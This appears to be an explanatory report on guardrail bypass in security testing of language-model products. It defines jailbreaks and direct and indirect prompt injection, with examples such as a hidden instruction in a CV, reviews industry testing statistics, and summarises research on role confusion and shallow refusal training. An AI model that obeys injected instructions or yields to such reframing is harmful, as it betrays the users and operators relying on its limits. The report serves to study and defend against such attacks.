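# Guardrail Bypass in Penetration Tests of Language Model Products

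## What are a language model's guardrails, and what is a penetration test of them?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people encounter one as a chatbot. Guardrails are measures meant to keep a model's inputs, outputs or actions within set limits. Some come from the model's training, and others are separate software around it. A guardrail bypass means getting a model, or the product built on it, to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent.

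Companies that put language models into their products now hire security testers to look for bypasses. The testers usually carry out a penetration test, which is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system, and then report their findings. The model is the target of the test, and using models to attack other systems is a separate subject.

The target of a penetration test may be a public model, which its provider offers to everyone through a chat product or a programming interface, or a custom application, which an organisation builds on a model with its own instructions, data and tools. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that different organisations often train the model, host it and build the application. Responsibility for guardrails is split in the same way.

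### One message through a shop's chatbot

A shoe shop, for example, might have a chatbot on its website. The shop pays a provider for access to the model instead of training its own, and has connected the chatbot to its returns policy and order system. A customer might ask where her boots are and whether she can send them back if they don't fit.

One guardrail is the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's conversation. Here it tells the model to discuss shoes and orders, stay polite and promise no discounts. The shop writes it and can change it in minutes, but it is only text, and the model usually, but not always, follows it. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open security community, warns that injected instructions can defeat any control that exists only in a system prompt.

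Her message then reaches an input filter. A content filter is a separate program, often itself a model, that checks text entering or leaving a language model. A question about boots passes, while an abusive message or obvious attempt to replace the shop's instructions may be blocked. The shop can build or buy this filter, and the provider may also run its own. NIST warns that such filters can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

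The model was not trained on the shop's returns policy, so the product searches the shop's documents and gives the model the relevant passage along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets a company change the information the model can use without retraining it.

The model then produces an answer. Before the shop started using the model, its provider trained it to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. This follows the main training and typically uses example answers and human judgements of which of two replies is better. Anyone who can retrain the model can also remove the refusals, a practice NIST lists as "fine-tuning circumvention". The customer with the boots is unaffected, because their question gives the model nothing to refuse.

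The model needs the order system to find her parcel. It writes a request for a lookup, and ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model as more text. An agent is a system that repeats this process to pursue a goal someone has given it, using the result of each step to choose the next. The shop's chatbot is a simple agent; others send email, edit files or spend money.

Tool permissions determine what those requests can achieve. The shop might write its lookup tool to return only the logged-in customer's orders, whatever order number the model supplies, and might hold every refund until an employee approves it. These guardrails belong to the shop, and they work even when an attack on the model succeeds. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that designers should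 focus on such safeguards, which involve no language model and behave the same way every time. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in the list of top risks kept by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, similarly recommends giving the model its own credentials with the least access it needs and having a person approve sensitive actions.

A model's agency is how much it can do through its data, tools and permissions. OWASP lists "excessive agency" as a separate risk, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) attributes it to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement of the latest edition (2026) that security must start from "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled".

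The last guardrail is an output filter, which checks the draft reply before the customer sees it. It might look for insults, a stranger's phone number, or passages from the system prompt, which some companies regard as a trade secret. The shop and the provider can each run one. The filter checks only the text of the reply, so it can't undo an action the model has already taken, such as triggering a refund.

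Some guardrails apply to the account rather than to individual messages. NIST's survey of defences includes caps on the number of queries, logs of what users do, identity checks and bans for abuse. A customer asking about a delivery or a return notices none of them.

### Safety limits, business limits and security limits

Safety limits keep a model from producing harmful content, regardless of the user or product. The provider sets most of them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that developers or users may override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every rule and instruction has an authority level, and that the higher level should prevail in a conflict. Helping a user make a bomb is a hard boundary, so the model should refuse. But it should generally write a comic insult about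 a user who asks for one, because the policy against abuse ranks lower than the user's request. The shoe shop could therefore give its chatbot a ruder tone, but it could not lift the rule on bombs.

Business limits come from the company that builds the product, and include staying on topic, keeping to the house style and making no promises about price. They depend on what the product is for. An essay on the French Revolution is a good answer from a general assistant, but would be mildly embarrassing from a shoe shop's chatbot. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a user who talks a car dealer's chatbot into quoting a price. How serious this is depends partly on whether the quote would legally bind the dealer.

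Security limits determine who may see or do what. For example, the chatbot must not reveal another customer's address or issue a refund to someone who is not owed one. Any online shop needs these access rules, with or without a language model, and the organisation that holds the data has to enforce them.

A reply can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. A reply that gives a stranger's home address is a data breach, even if it is courteous, on topic and free of harmful language. It contains nothing that a filter for toxic content is built to catch. A chatbot can also swear without exposing anyone's data.

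Not all testing firms classify failures the same way. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), from a company that sells penetration tests, divides them into two categories. "Security of AI" covers attacks on the system, such as prompt injection and model theft, and "AI safety" covers bias, misinformation and harmful output. An unauthorised discount fits neither category well. Providers and the people who report these failures disagree about which ones count as vulnerabilities.

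### Bypass, jailbreak and prompt injection

Guardrail bypass is the broadest of these terms. It refers to a result, which an ordinary request can sometimes produce. Suppose the shop forgot to make its lookup tool check who owns an order. A customer asks about an order number that isn't his, and the chatbot gives him a stranger's address. He hasn't overridden an instruction or tricked the model, but a security limit has failed. NIST describes a similar weakness in retrieval systems, where users can sometimes get the full text of a document or a set of database rows just by asking, even though the application should only summarise it.

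A jailbreak is a bypass in which the user gets the model to break its provider's or developer's rules. In a harmless example, a user asks a public model for a limerick full of swear words. The model declines, and the user keeps reframing the request until the model writes the limerick.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a model has broken a rule. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of the spec, says that the model should not provide shoplifting methods on request but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. A thief could get the same information by posing as a shop owner. OpenAI treats this as misuse by the person, not misbehaviour by the model, so a tester who gets the same answer with the same cover story has found very little.

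Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text. For example, a customer of the shoe shop enters instructions that override the shop's, and the chatbot writes a poem praising a rival's boots. This is also a jailbreak, because the user makes the model break the developer's rules.

In indirect injection, the instructions are hidden in material the model reads. David C's example is a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains an invisible instruction to approve it for interview, and the model follows it. The recruiter, the only user, has broken no rule and is the victim. NIST notes that a third party mounts this kind of attack, and the harm often falls on the person using the system.

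These definitions are tidier than ordinary usage. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Under Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if it depends on joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. The poem about boots passes this test, but the limerick doesn't. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* describes jailbreaking as a goal an attacker may have, and prompt injection as one method of reaching it that is also useful for other goals.

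Standard-setting bodies have changed how they define prompt injection. OWASP's early entry treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. By 2025, SC Media recounts, its definition had become much broader. The 2026 edition, in Infosecurity Magazine's summary, counts any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even input from a legitimate user, so a customer could commit a prompt injection by accident. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, faulted an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for filing jailbreaking under prompt injection. The 2025 edition has a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", that can include both. Comparing counts of "prompt injection" across two reports therefore requires checking their definitions, since the same input may be classed as injection in one report and as a jailbreak, or not as an attack,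 in the other.

### The penetration test

Penetration testing is much older than language models. NIST's *penetration testing* page collects seven definitions from government publications. One, from NIST's catalogue of security controls, describes assessors who, "typically working under specific constraints", try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. Another, from its guide to technical testing, adds that testers imitate real attacks, often on real systems and data, and that most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than a single weakness would.

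That last point also applies to chatbots. An injection that produces a poem about a rival's boots does little harm by itself. But if the chatbot also has a lookup tool that fails to check who owns an order, an outsider might be able to use the injection to collect addresses.

The constraints in the definition separate a test from a break-in. NIST (2008) uses the term "rules of engagement" for the detailed guidelines and limits set before a security test. Under the control catalogue, as quoted by Pivot Point Security (2018), all parties agree to these rules in advance. The rules record the scope, which is what the testers may touch, and the authorisation, which is the owner's permission to touch it. For the shoe shop, the scope might include the website chatbot, two dummy customer accounts and a copy of the order system for ten working days, and exclude the payment service. The shop can authorise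 testing of its own systems but not the provider's.

At the end of the test, the client gets a list of findings. Each finding describes one weakness, with steps to reproduce it and a severity rating, usually on a scale that runs up to "critical". Cobalt calls a finding "serious" if it is rated high or critical. Language models complicate both the reproduction steps and the rating. The same input may succeed on one try and fail on the next, so OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report how often an attack worked rather than just whether it worked.

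Severity depends heavily on the setting. The same guide has testers consider who the audience is, what it knows about the system, and how easily a user could find the same dangerous content elsewhere. For agents, testers should also consider how much the system does without human involvement and whether anyone can undo the damage.

Such tests also find flaws unrelated to guardrails. In Cobalt's 2024 tests of language model products, the most common finding was SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. It made up 19.4% of findings, compared with 11.5% for prompt injection. These figures cover one firm's customers and should not be taken to represent the whole market, but they show that the results of a "language model penetration test" can consist largely of ordinary web flaws.

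### Red teaming, bug bounties and benchmarks

AI red teaming is the practice most similar to penetration testing, and many people use the two names interchangeably. NIST defines it as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. This is broader than defeating security features. The red teaming guide that OWASP announced in January 2025 covers issues ranging from toxicity and bias to data exposure, and it involves legal and ethics staff as well as security engineers. A red team might examine whether the shoe shop's chatbot gives worse advice to customers who write in broken English. A penetration tester normally wouldn't, because no access rule is involved.

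The boundary is not firm, however. OWASP AI Exchange leaves conventional penetration testing out of its guidance on AI security testing, on the ground that other resources already cover it. Yet the same guide describes a penetration test for agents, and the first layer of that test is prompt injection against the model. A buyer will therefore learn more about what a test covers from the contract's scope than from its title.

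A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report rather than the days they work. The system's owner authorises in advance anyone who follows the published rules. A bounty can run for years with hundreds of participants, but none of them has to examine any particular part of the system. A penetration test gives a small team a fixed period and an agreed list of things to cover, so the client can ask what the team tried without success.

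A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It lets testers compare models and is easy to repeat after every update. But no general benchmark can establish whether the shoe shop's chatbot will reveal the shop's orders. OWASP AI Exchange has testers begin with a collection of known attacks, much like a benchmark's, and then adapt them to the data the product holds and the actions it can take.

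NIST cautions that all such evaluations measure a system at a particular moment and may miss what an attacker with more time, more resources or better luck would find. Penetration tests have this limitation partly because the testers stop on a date set by contract, while attackers can keep going.

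## How routine has guardrail testing become, and why?

Security firms now sell tests of language model products as an ordinary service, and most of the companies they survey say they buy such tests. The tests usually include attempts at guardrail bypass, because the checklist that testers commonly start from lists prompt injection first. The frequency of bypass testing across the whole trade is harder to establish, because the firms publish growth rates, shares of findings and survey answers, but not the number of penetration tests in which someone tried to get past a model's guardrails.

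### From public jailbreaks to a checklist

Jailbreaking began as something ordinary users did in public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days people were posting conversations in which they had got around its refusals, often by putting a forbidden request in a story. Willison had named prompt injection that September. Cobalt dates its first commercial tests of language model products to the same year.

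Testers had no agreed list of things to look for until August 2023, when OWASP published its first top ten risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition, including the one from 2026. The list doesn't cover how to test for these risks, so OWASP followed it with a red teaming guide in January 2025 and the AI Testing Guide, a catalogue of individual tests, in November 2025. OWASP still classes the testing guide as an "incubator" project, its label for work at an early stage.

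The firms mostly cite OWASP's list. *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the consultancy Kroll, describes a testing method that uses the list as a baseline and then goes beyond it. Cobalt recommends it as a minimum. A company that orders a test from either firm can therefore expect some work on prompt injection, whether or not it asked for any.

### How many companies test

The most quoted figure on adoption comes from a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners that Cobalt commissioned in early 2025. It found that 66% of organisations regularly assess their generative AI products, with penetration testing among the methods. A headline in the same report mistakenly gives the share as only one-third, which, according to the text beneath it, is the share that does not test regularly.

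Cobalt's later release, *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap*, may repeat the mistake. It covers a different survey, of 150 senior security leaders, and also reports that only one-third of organisations assess their AI regularly. This could be a new and much worse result, but the release gives no percentage for it and the claim closely resembles the faulty headline, so 66% is the safer number to use.

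A third figure is far higher. According to Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), 95% of firms had run a penetration test on their language model applications in the past year. Both numbers could be right if many companies test a product only once, perhaps before launch. A single test goes out of date quickly because models and system prompts change often.

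Breaking these surveys down by industry is risky. Cobalt reports that only 33% of education organisations test regularly, and treats this as a sign of overconfidence. Its other education figures are 67% and 100%. All three are multiples of a third, as they would be if only three people had answered.

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties and sells security testing, asked a more precise question of just over 300 security leaders in January and February 2026. It found that 66% formally test at least 61% of their AI systems. The match with Cobalt's 66% is a coincidence, because Cobalt counted organisations that test regularly, while HackerOne counted those that test most of their AI systems. HackerOne also limited its sample to companies with at least $250 million in revenue, and to people who track, manage or test AI systems as part of their job. This excluded companies where nobody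 has that job, which are presumably less likely to test.

In the same release, the seller's headline overstates the survey's findings. According to the headline, 89% of organisations that "lack testing" report more frequent attacks. In the body, 89% is the share of leaders at organisations with lower test coverage who reported any AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year, compared with 84% of all respondents. That difference is small, and the lower-coverage organisations may test up to 60% of their systems.

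Records of actual work are better evidence than survey answers, but scarcer. Kroll completed more than 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025, or about two a week, and has over 30 consultants who do this work. That makes it a real line of business, but a modest one compared with security testing overall. CyberCX (2026), an Australian security firm owned by Accenture, reports more than 7,500 testing engagements of all kinds over three years, or about 2,500 a year.

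The broadest count comes from bug bounties. HackerOne (2025) announced that 1,121 customer programmes had AI in scope that year, 270% more than the year before. Its full *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) defines the number more loosely, as programmes that either had AI in scope or received a valid report of an AI flaw. The 1,121 programmes are a little over half of the roughly 1,950 on the platform. But a programme with AI in scope does not necessarily pay for jailbreaks, and many companies accept only bypasses that expose data or allow an unauthorised action.

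Testers have taken up AI work more slowly. In HackerOne's survey of its researchers, 19% listed AI and language models as a focus, up from 9% a year earlier, while 96% listed web applications. But 41% said they already test AI assets as part of their work. Many of them are probably web testers who come across a chatbot on a site they were already examining.

### What the tests find

Tests of AI products turn up a higher share of serious problems than tests of other software. The best-known figures come from the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses Cobalt's records of more than 16,500 penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI and language model products as high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests. Clients had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier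 but still the lowest rate for any type of test.

Half of CyberCX's penetration tests of AI applications had at least one severe finding, which the firm says is almost double the rate for web applications. Both CyberCX and Cobalt report higher rates for AI applications, but their percentages can't be compared directly because Cobalt's is a share of findings and CyberCX's is a share of tests.

Suppose a firm tests ten chatbots and records 50 findings, 16 of them serious. Cobalt's method gives 32%, the share of findings that are serious. CyberCX's method gives the share of tests with at least one serious finding, which would be 20% if all 16 came from two products and 100% if they were spread across all ten. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the findings were distributed.

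People easily confuse the share of tests that find serious vulnerabilities with the share of findings that are serious. In its April 2025 release, Cobalt stated that a third of tests found serious vulnerabilities, but the figure in its own data was a third of findings.

The share of findings that are serious also depends on how many trivial ones the testers write down. A report on an old web application might list two serious flaws and 30 small configuration faults, so about 6% of its findings would be serious. A report on a new chatbot might list two serious flaws and four minor ones, which would make the share about 33%. This could explain part of the gap between 32% and 12%. CyberCX's count by test avoids the problem.

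Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) emphasizes that the ratio between AI products and everything else was the same two years running, at about 2.7 to one, and treats this as proof that the problem is not a passing effect of new technology. But the 2025 figure pooled AI tests from 2022 to early 2025, and the 2026 report draws on five years of data. If the 2026 figure is also pooled, the two figures share many tests, and the ratio would have changed slowly even if new products had improved.

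The rise in the repair rate is more encouraging. For comparison, clients fixed 77.3% of high-risk findings in programming interfaces. However, the typical time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36, which Cobalt attributes to clients taking on harder problems.

These firms also test some targets that are weaker than AI products. CyberCX found a severe problem in 77% of its social engineering tests, in which testers try to deceive a client's staff, compared with 29% of all its assessments in 2025.

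### Prompt injection has overtaken SQL injection

SQL injection ranked first in Cobalt's 2024 findings, insecure output handling second, and prompt injection only third. Insecure output handling means that a product passes the model's text to other software without checking it. For example, a chatbot's reply might contain code that then runs in the customer's browser.

By 2026, prompt injection had become the largest category of findings that Cobalt lists. It made up 37.6% of findings, more than three times its earlier share.

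| Type of finding | Share of AI findings, Cobalt 2024 | Share of AI findings, Cobalt 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| SQL injection | 19.4% | not given |
| Stored cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) | 9.7% | not given |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Excessive agency | not given | 4.0% |

The 2026 figures don't account for roughly two-fifths of the findings, many of which could be ordinary web flaws. Cobalt warns that a language model adds new risks to an application without removing old ones such as SQL injection. The firm also gives prompt injection a severity figure of 34.4%, apparently the share of those findings that testers rated high risk. That is close to the average for all AI findings, so prompt injection stands out more for how often testers report it than for its severity.

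Several things could explain the jump. Companies may have connected models to more documents and tools, giving attackers more places to put instructions. Testers have had two more years of practice, and they may also classify more findings as prompt injection because OWASP's definition has grown broader. Cobalt's figures can't separate these causes, and they cover only one firm's clients.

Kroll offers weaker support for the same trend. Its testers "frequently discovered" prompt injection across their AI assessments, but the firm gives no rate.

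### What the bug bounty figures measure

HackerOne reports that valid reports of prompt injection on its platform rose 540% in a year, to 6.4 times the earlier number, and calls prompt injection the fastest-growing threat in AI security. It does not give the starting number, and a large percentage increase is easier to reach from a small one.

More companies were also inviting reports. Over the same period, the number of programmes with AI grew to 3.7 times its previous level, while the number of valid AI reports of all kinds grew to 3.1 times its previous level, so each programme received about 16% fewer on average. Prompt injection reports, however, rose by about 70% per programme.

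Some of the growth in AI reports probably also reflects higher pay rather than weaker guardrails. Total rewards for AI flaws rose 339%, so the average payment per valid report went up by about two-fifths. HackerOne has evidence that researchers respond to pay. In 68 cases where a programme cut its bounties by at least a fifth, valid reports fell by 22% on average over the following 12 weeks.

Growth in valid AI reports appears to have slowed sharply. HackerOne (2026) reports a 222% rise over two years, and the previous edition reported a 210% rise for the first of those years. If both editions measure from the same starting point, reports grew by only about 4% in the second year. The starting points may differ, however, because HackerOne could have revised its old counts or redefined what it treats as an AI report.

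The categories appear to have changed. The 2025 edition sorts reports under headings from OWASP's older list, such as "overreliance" and "insecure output handling". The figures that HackerOne highlights in 2026 use names from the newer list: system prompt leakage (up 557%), misinformation (up 455%) and improper output handling (up 264%). Prompt injection is not among them. OWASP first gave system prompt leakage its own entry in the 2025 version of its list, so part of the 557% increase may be reports that researchers would previously have filed under other headings. HackerOne saw the same effect in its access control data, where it attributed a fall in one category and rises in two others to more precise labelling.

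None of these categories is the same as guardrail bypass. Cobalt recorded one bypass as prompt injection, after a tester got an educational chatbot past its content filters, and another as excessive agency, after a different tester coaxed a financial tool beyond its permitted scope. "Insecure output handling" can describe a product whose guardrails all held but whose developers trusted the model's text too much. Adding up findings in the OWASP categories would therefore miss some bypasses and include flaws that are not bypasses.

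HackerOne divides its AI reports into two broad categories, security and safety. Security issues, including prompt injection and exposed endpoints, accounted for 65% of the growth in valid AI reports in 2025, and safety issues, such as unethical misuse or unreliable output, accounted for 35%. Guardrail bypasses fall into both categories.

### Why companies buy the tests

Many companies were already paying for penetration tests when they added a language model to their products. In Cobalt's 2025 release, 82% of respondents said that customers or regulators require them to provide assurance about the security of their software. The question was about software in general, but a business customer who asks for a test report will expect it to cover the new chatbot too. The supplier's simplest way to meet that expectation is to add the chatbot to the scope of the test.

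Established compliance schemes work in the same way. Of the 150 leaders surveyed, 63% told Cobalt that requirements such as SOC 2 and HIPAA remain critical. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, which business buyers often ask to see. HIPAA is the US law on the privacy of health records. Both apply to the data that a language model can reach, although neither was written for language models. A bypass that reveals a patient's records is a problem under HIPAA, whatever method the attacker used.

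Companies are also adding AI faster than their security staff would like. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that 97% of respondents are adding AI to their software and services, but only 51% felt able to keep up with the security implications, down from 64% a year before. Security managers in that position have an obvious reason to buy an outside test. In HackerOne's 2024 survey, 68% of security professionals named an external review as the most effective way to reduce the risks of an AI system.

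Past incidents probably add to the demand for guardrail testing. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 19% of organisations confirmed an AI security incident. In 44% of those cases, though, the cause was staff using AI tools that the company had not approved, for instance by pasting confidential figures into a public chatbot. A penetration test of the company's own product would not have found that.

The testing firms encourage this demand, and nearly all the figures in this section come from them. Cobalt's 2026 release ends with its technology chief urging companies to adopt continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) advises clients to treat AI testing as a separate discipline instead of adding it to existing web tests. The advice is technically sound, because a web tester's checklist won't show whether a model can be made to ignore its instructions,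 but it also means that clients buy two tests. HackerOne sells a product called Agentic Prompt Injection Testing.

Cobalt has a commercial motive, but Cyentia analyzed its test records and an outside research firm ran the survey. Outside analysts still can't correct for selection bias in the records, which cover only products whose companies chose to pay for a test. Those companies might take more care than average, which would make their products safer than the typical chatbot, or they might mainly test the products that worry them most, which would make the tested products less safe. The published data don't show which bias is larger.

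Testers have had a reason to learn the new skills. Cobalt reports that 37% of the 150 leaders surveyed said a need for AI-specific expertise would motivate them to change testing firms, and 23% complained that their current testers lack specialised knowledge. Among HackerOne's researchers, 58% were building skills in AI security. The company also reports that 82% were working on prompt injection, but that figure must refer to a smaller group, presumably those already studying AI security.

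### What the law requires

Custom has done more than law to make guardrail testing routine. Cobalt observed in 2025 that rules on AI security were still taking shape, and that compliance was not yet as strong a driver as it is elsewhere in security. This is fairly credible, since Cobalt would benefit from a legal duty to test and so has little reason to understate the role of compliance.

The clearest legal duty to test comes from Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2025. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A business that only connects such a model to its website does not have this duty.

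The Act classes some applications as "high-risk" based on their use, whichever model they contain. Software that screens job applicants is one example, so the recruiter whose model obeyed a hidden instruction in a CV would be using a high-risk system. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. It does not specify a penetration test, but a provider would struggle to show that a system withstands attacks without attacking it. This part of the Act was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

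A shoe shop's chatbot falls under neither article. If it gives customers access to their orders, European data protection law still requires the shop to keep those records secure and test its safeguards regularly. That requirement predates the chatbot, and its wording does not mention language models.

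## Why can guardrails be bypassed?

Guardrails that depend on a language model fail for four main reasons. The model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data, its refusals are a learned tendency, content filters misread some text, and a stricter filter blocks more of the harmless messages.

### Instructions and data arrive together

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a customer asks the shoe shop's chatbot about a return, the chatbot's software combines the system prompt, the question and the passage from the returns policy into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the reply is complete. David C points out that nothing in this process separates instructions from data. The shop's rule against discounts and a stranger's product review affect the reply in the same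 way, by changing which token is likely to come next.

SQL injection looks like the same problem. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a page lets staff search for orders by surname, and a careless developer builds each command by pasting in whatever the user typed. The database receives a single string, and nothing in it marks which part the user typed.

Parameterised queries solved this. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the developer defines all the SQL code first, with gaps for the values, and passes the values in later. This fixes the command's structure, so the database can only compare the surname with the names in its table. Someone who types a database command gets no results because it matches no surname in the table. The method works without anyone having to recognise or predict malicious text.

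A prompt does not separate instructions from data. A developer can put markers around the customer's text and tell the model to treat it as data, but the markers and the instruction are only more tokens that influence the model's prediction. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. A shop's chatbot could become one if it can query the order system and customers can't. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make such attacks less likely and less damaging.

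He also writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites. That seems too optimistic, because it was the most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 tests of language model products. SQL injection has a complete fix, but it protects only the products whose developers use it, while even careful developers have no complete fix for prompt injection.

Model providers have tried to create a boundary by labeling each part of the sequence with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these labels. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on identical passages of web text under different labels. The probe could therefore learn only the effect of the label.

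The researchers then gave the models text whose style conflicted with its label. In one model, text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label registered as 88% user and 9% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

A different model design might separate instructions from data better. *ASIDE* (2025) gives a word one internal representation when it is part of an instruction and another when it is data, because ordinary fine-tuning of a standard model can't enforce the separation. But the model still has to use the data to produce its answer. Unlike a database, it is also often expected to act on requests in the data, for example when a user tells an assistant to deal with an email.

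### Refusal is a learned tendency

Refusal training only makes a model more likely to refuse; it doesn't add a rule that software checks before each reply. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why this training fails: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a user can create a situation in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation of the text. The model may then answer. Wei and colleagues trace this to the training objective. The objective for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 was based, penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so safety training always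 involves a trade-off.

Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns its general abilities from far more text, and more varied text, than its safety training contains. It can therefore understand requests in forms that the safety examples never covered, and it may answer them as it would any other request. A test suite can have the same gap. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by NVISO, a firm that sells security testing, describes an unnamed team that tested its chatbot against known jailbreaks. Two days after launch, a user extracted the system prompt with a variation that the suite didn't include.

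Wei and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own red teaming, and for every request at least one of their methods worked on each model. The control experiments are better evidence for the explanation, because the method stopped working when the researchers reversed the instructions that were supposed to create a conflict. This confirmation is still indirect, since they had no access to the training data.

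They also argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Some of their inputs failed on GPT-3.5 only because it couldn't interpret them, while GPT-4 could and sometimes complied. Later evidence supports this. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that capability benchmark scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The effort a developer puts into guarding against a particular risk seems to matter much more. Testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only ten minutes to get other harmful content.

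Targeted training can also leave a model resistant only to the attacks it has seen. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, whose published failure rates against standard jailbreaks were 4% or less. A new kind of attack succeeded between 17% and 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models, and more than 80% of the time on the other three. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised familiar attacks. OpenAI has since replaced those models, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports that mismatched generalisation persists.

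### Refusal training may affect only the start of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment. In the version of Llama-2 they tested, 96.1% of replies to harmful requests began with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology.

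Starting a reply with a refusal phrase can prevent most harmful answers, even without refusal training. The original Llama-2 model, before any such training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers started its replies with a phrase of refusal, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

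They then compared the trained and original models at each position in a harmful answer. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over every possible next token x, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities the two models assign to x. The divergence is zero when the models make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a trained model has begun a harmful answer, it will continue much as the original would.

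Guardrails can be bypassed partly because few training examples show a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example replies rarely start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. When training instead scores the model's own replies, those replies soon all begin with a refusal, so the model gets almost no practice at stopping once it has started to answer.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal is under way, the original model can already predict the rest of it, so training has little left to correct. The gradient of the model's prediction determines how far training can shift it. If the model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, that gradient is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. This limit is 0.2C at a probability of 98% and 0.02C at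 99.98%. However, the probabilities measured in real models were closer to 50%, where the limit is C and barely constrains the gradient. The theorem therefore explains why training would affect the early tokens more, but not how much more.

It is less certain that the newest models still have this weakness. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper as its evidence. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, which are also old.

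Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, provide newer evidence of a related weakness, which is that refusal is concentrated in a few parts of the network. They used three methods to train three small open models, including Qwen3 from 2025, to refuse. Training on examples that reason about whether a request is safe spread refusal more evenly through the layers of two of the models. But no method met all three of the researchers' goals, which were refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits.

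A model may also detect harm without acting on it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally open a reply partway through harmful answers and measured the model's internal state there. The signs of harm at those markers became clearer as the answer went on.

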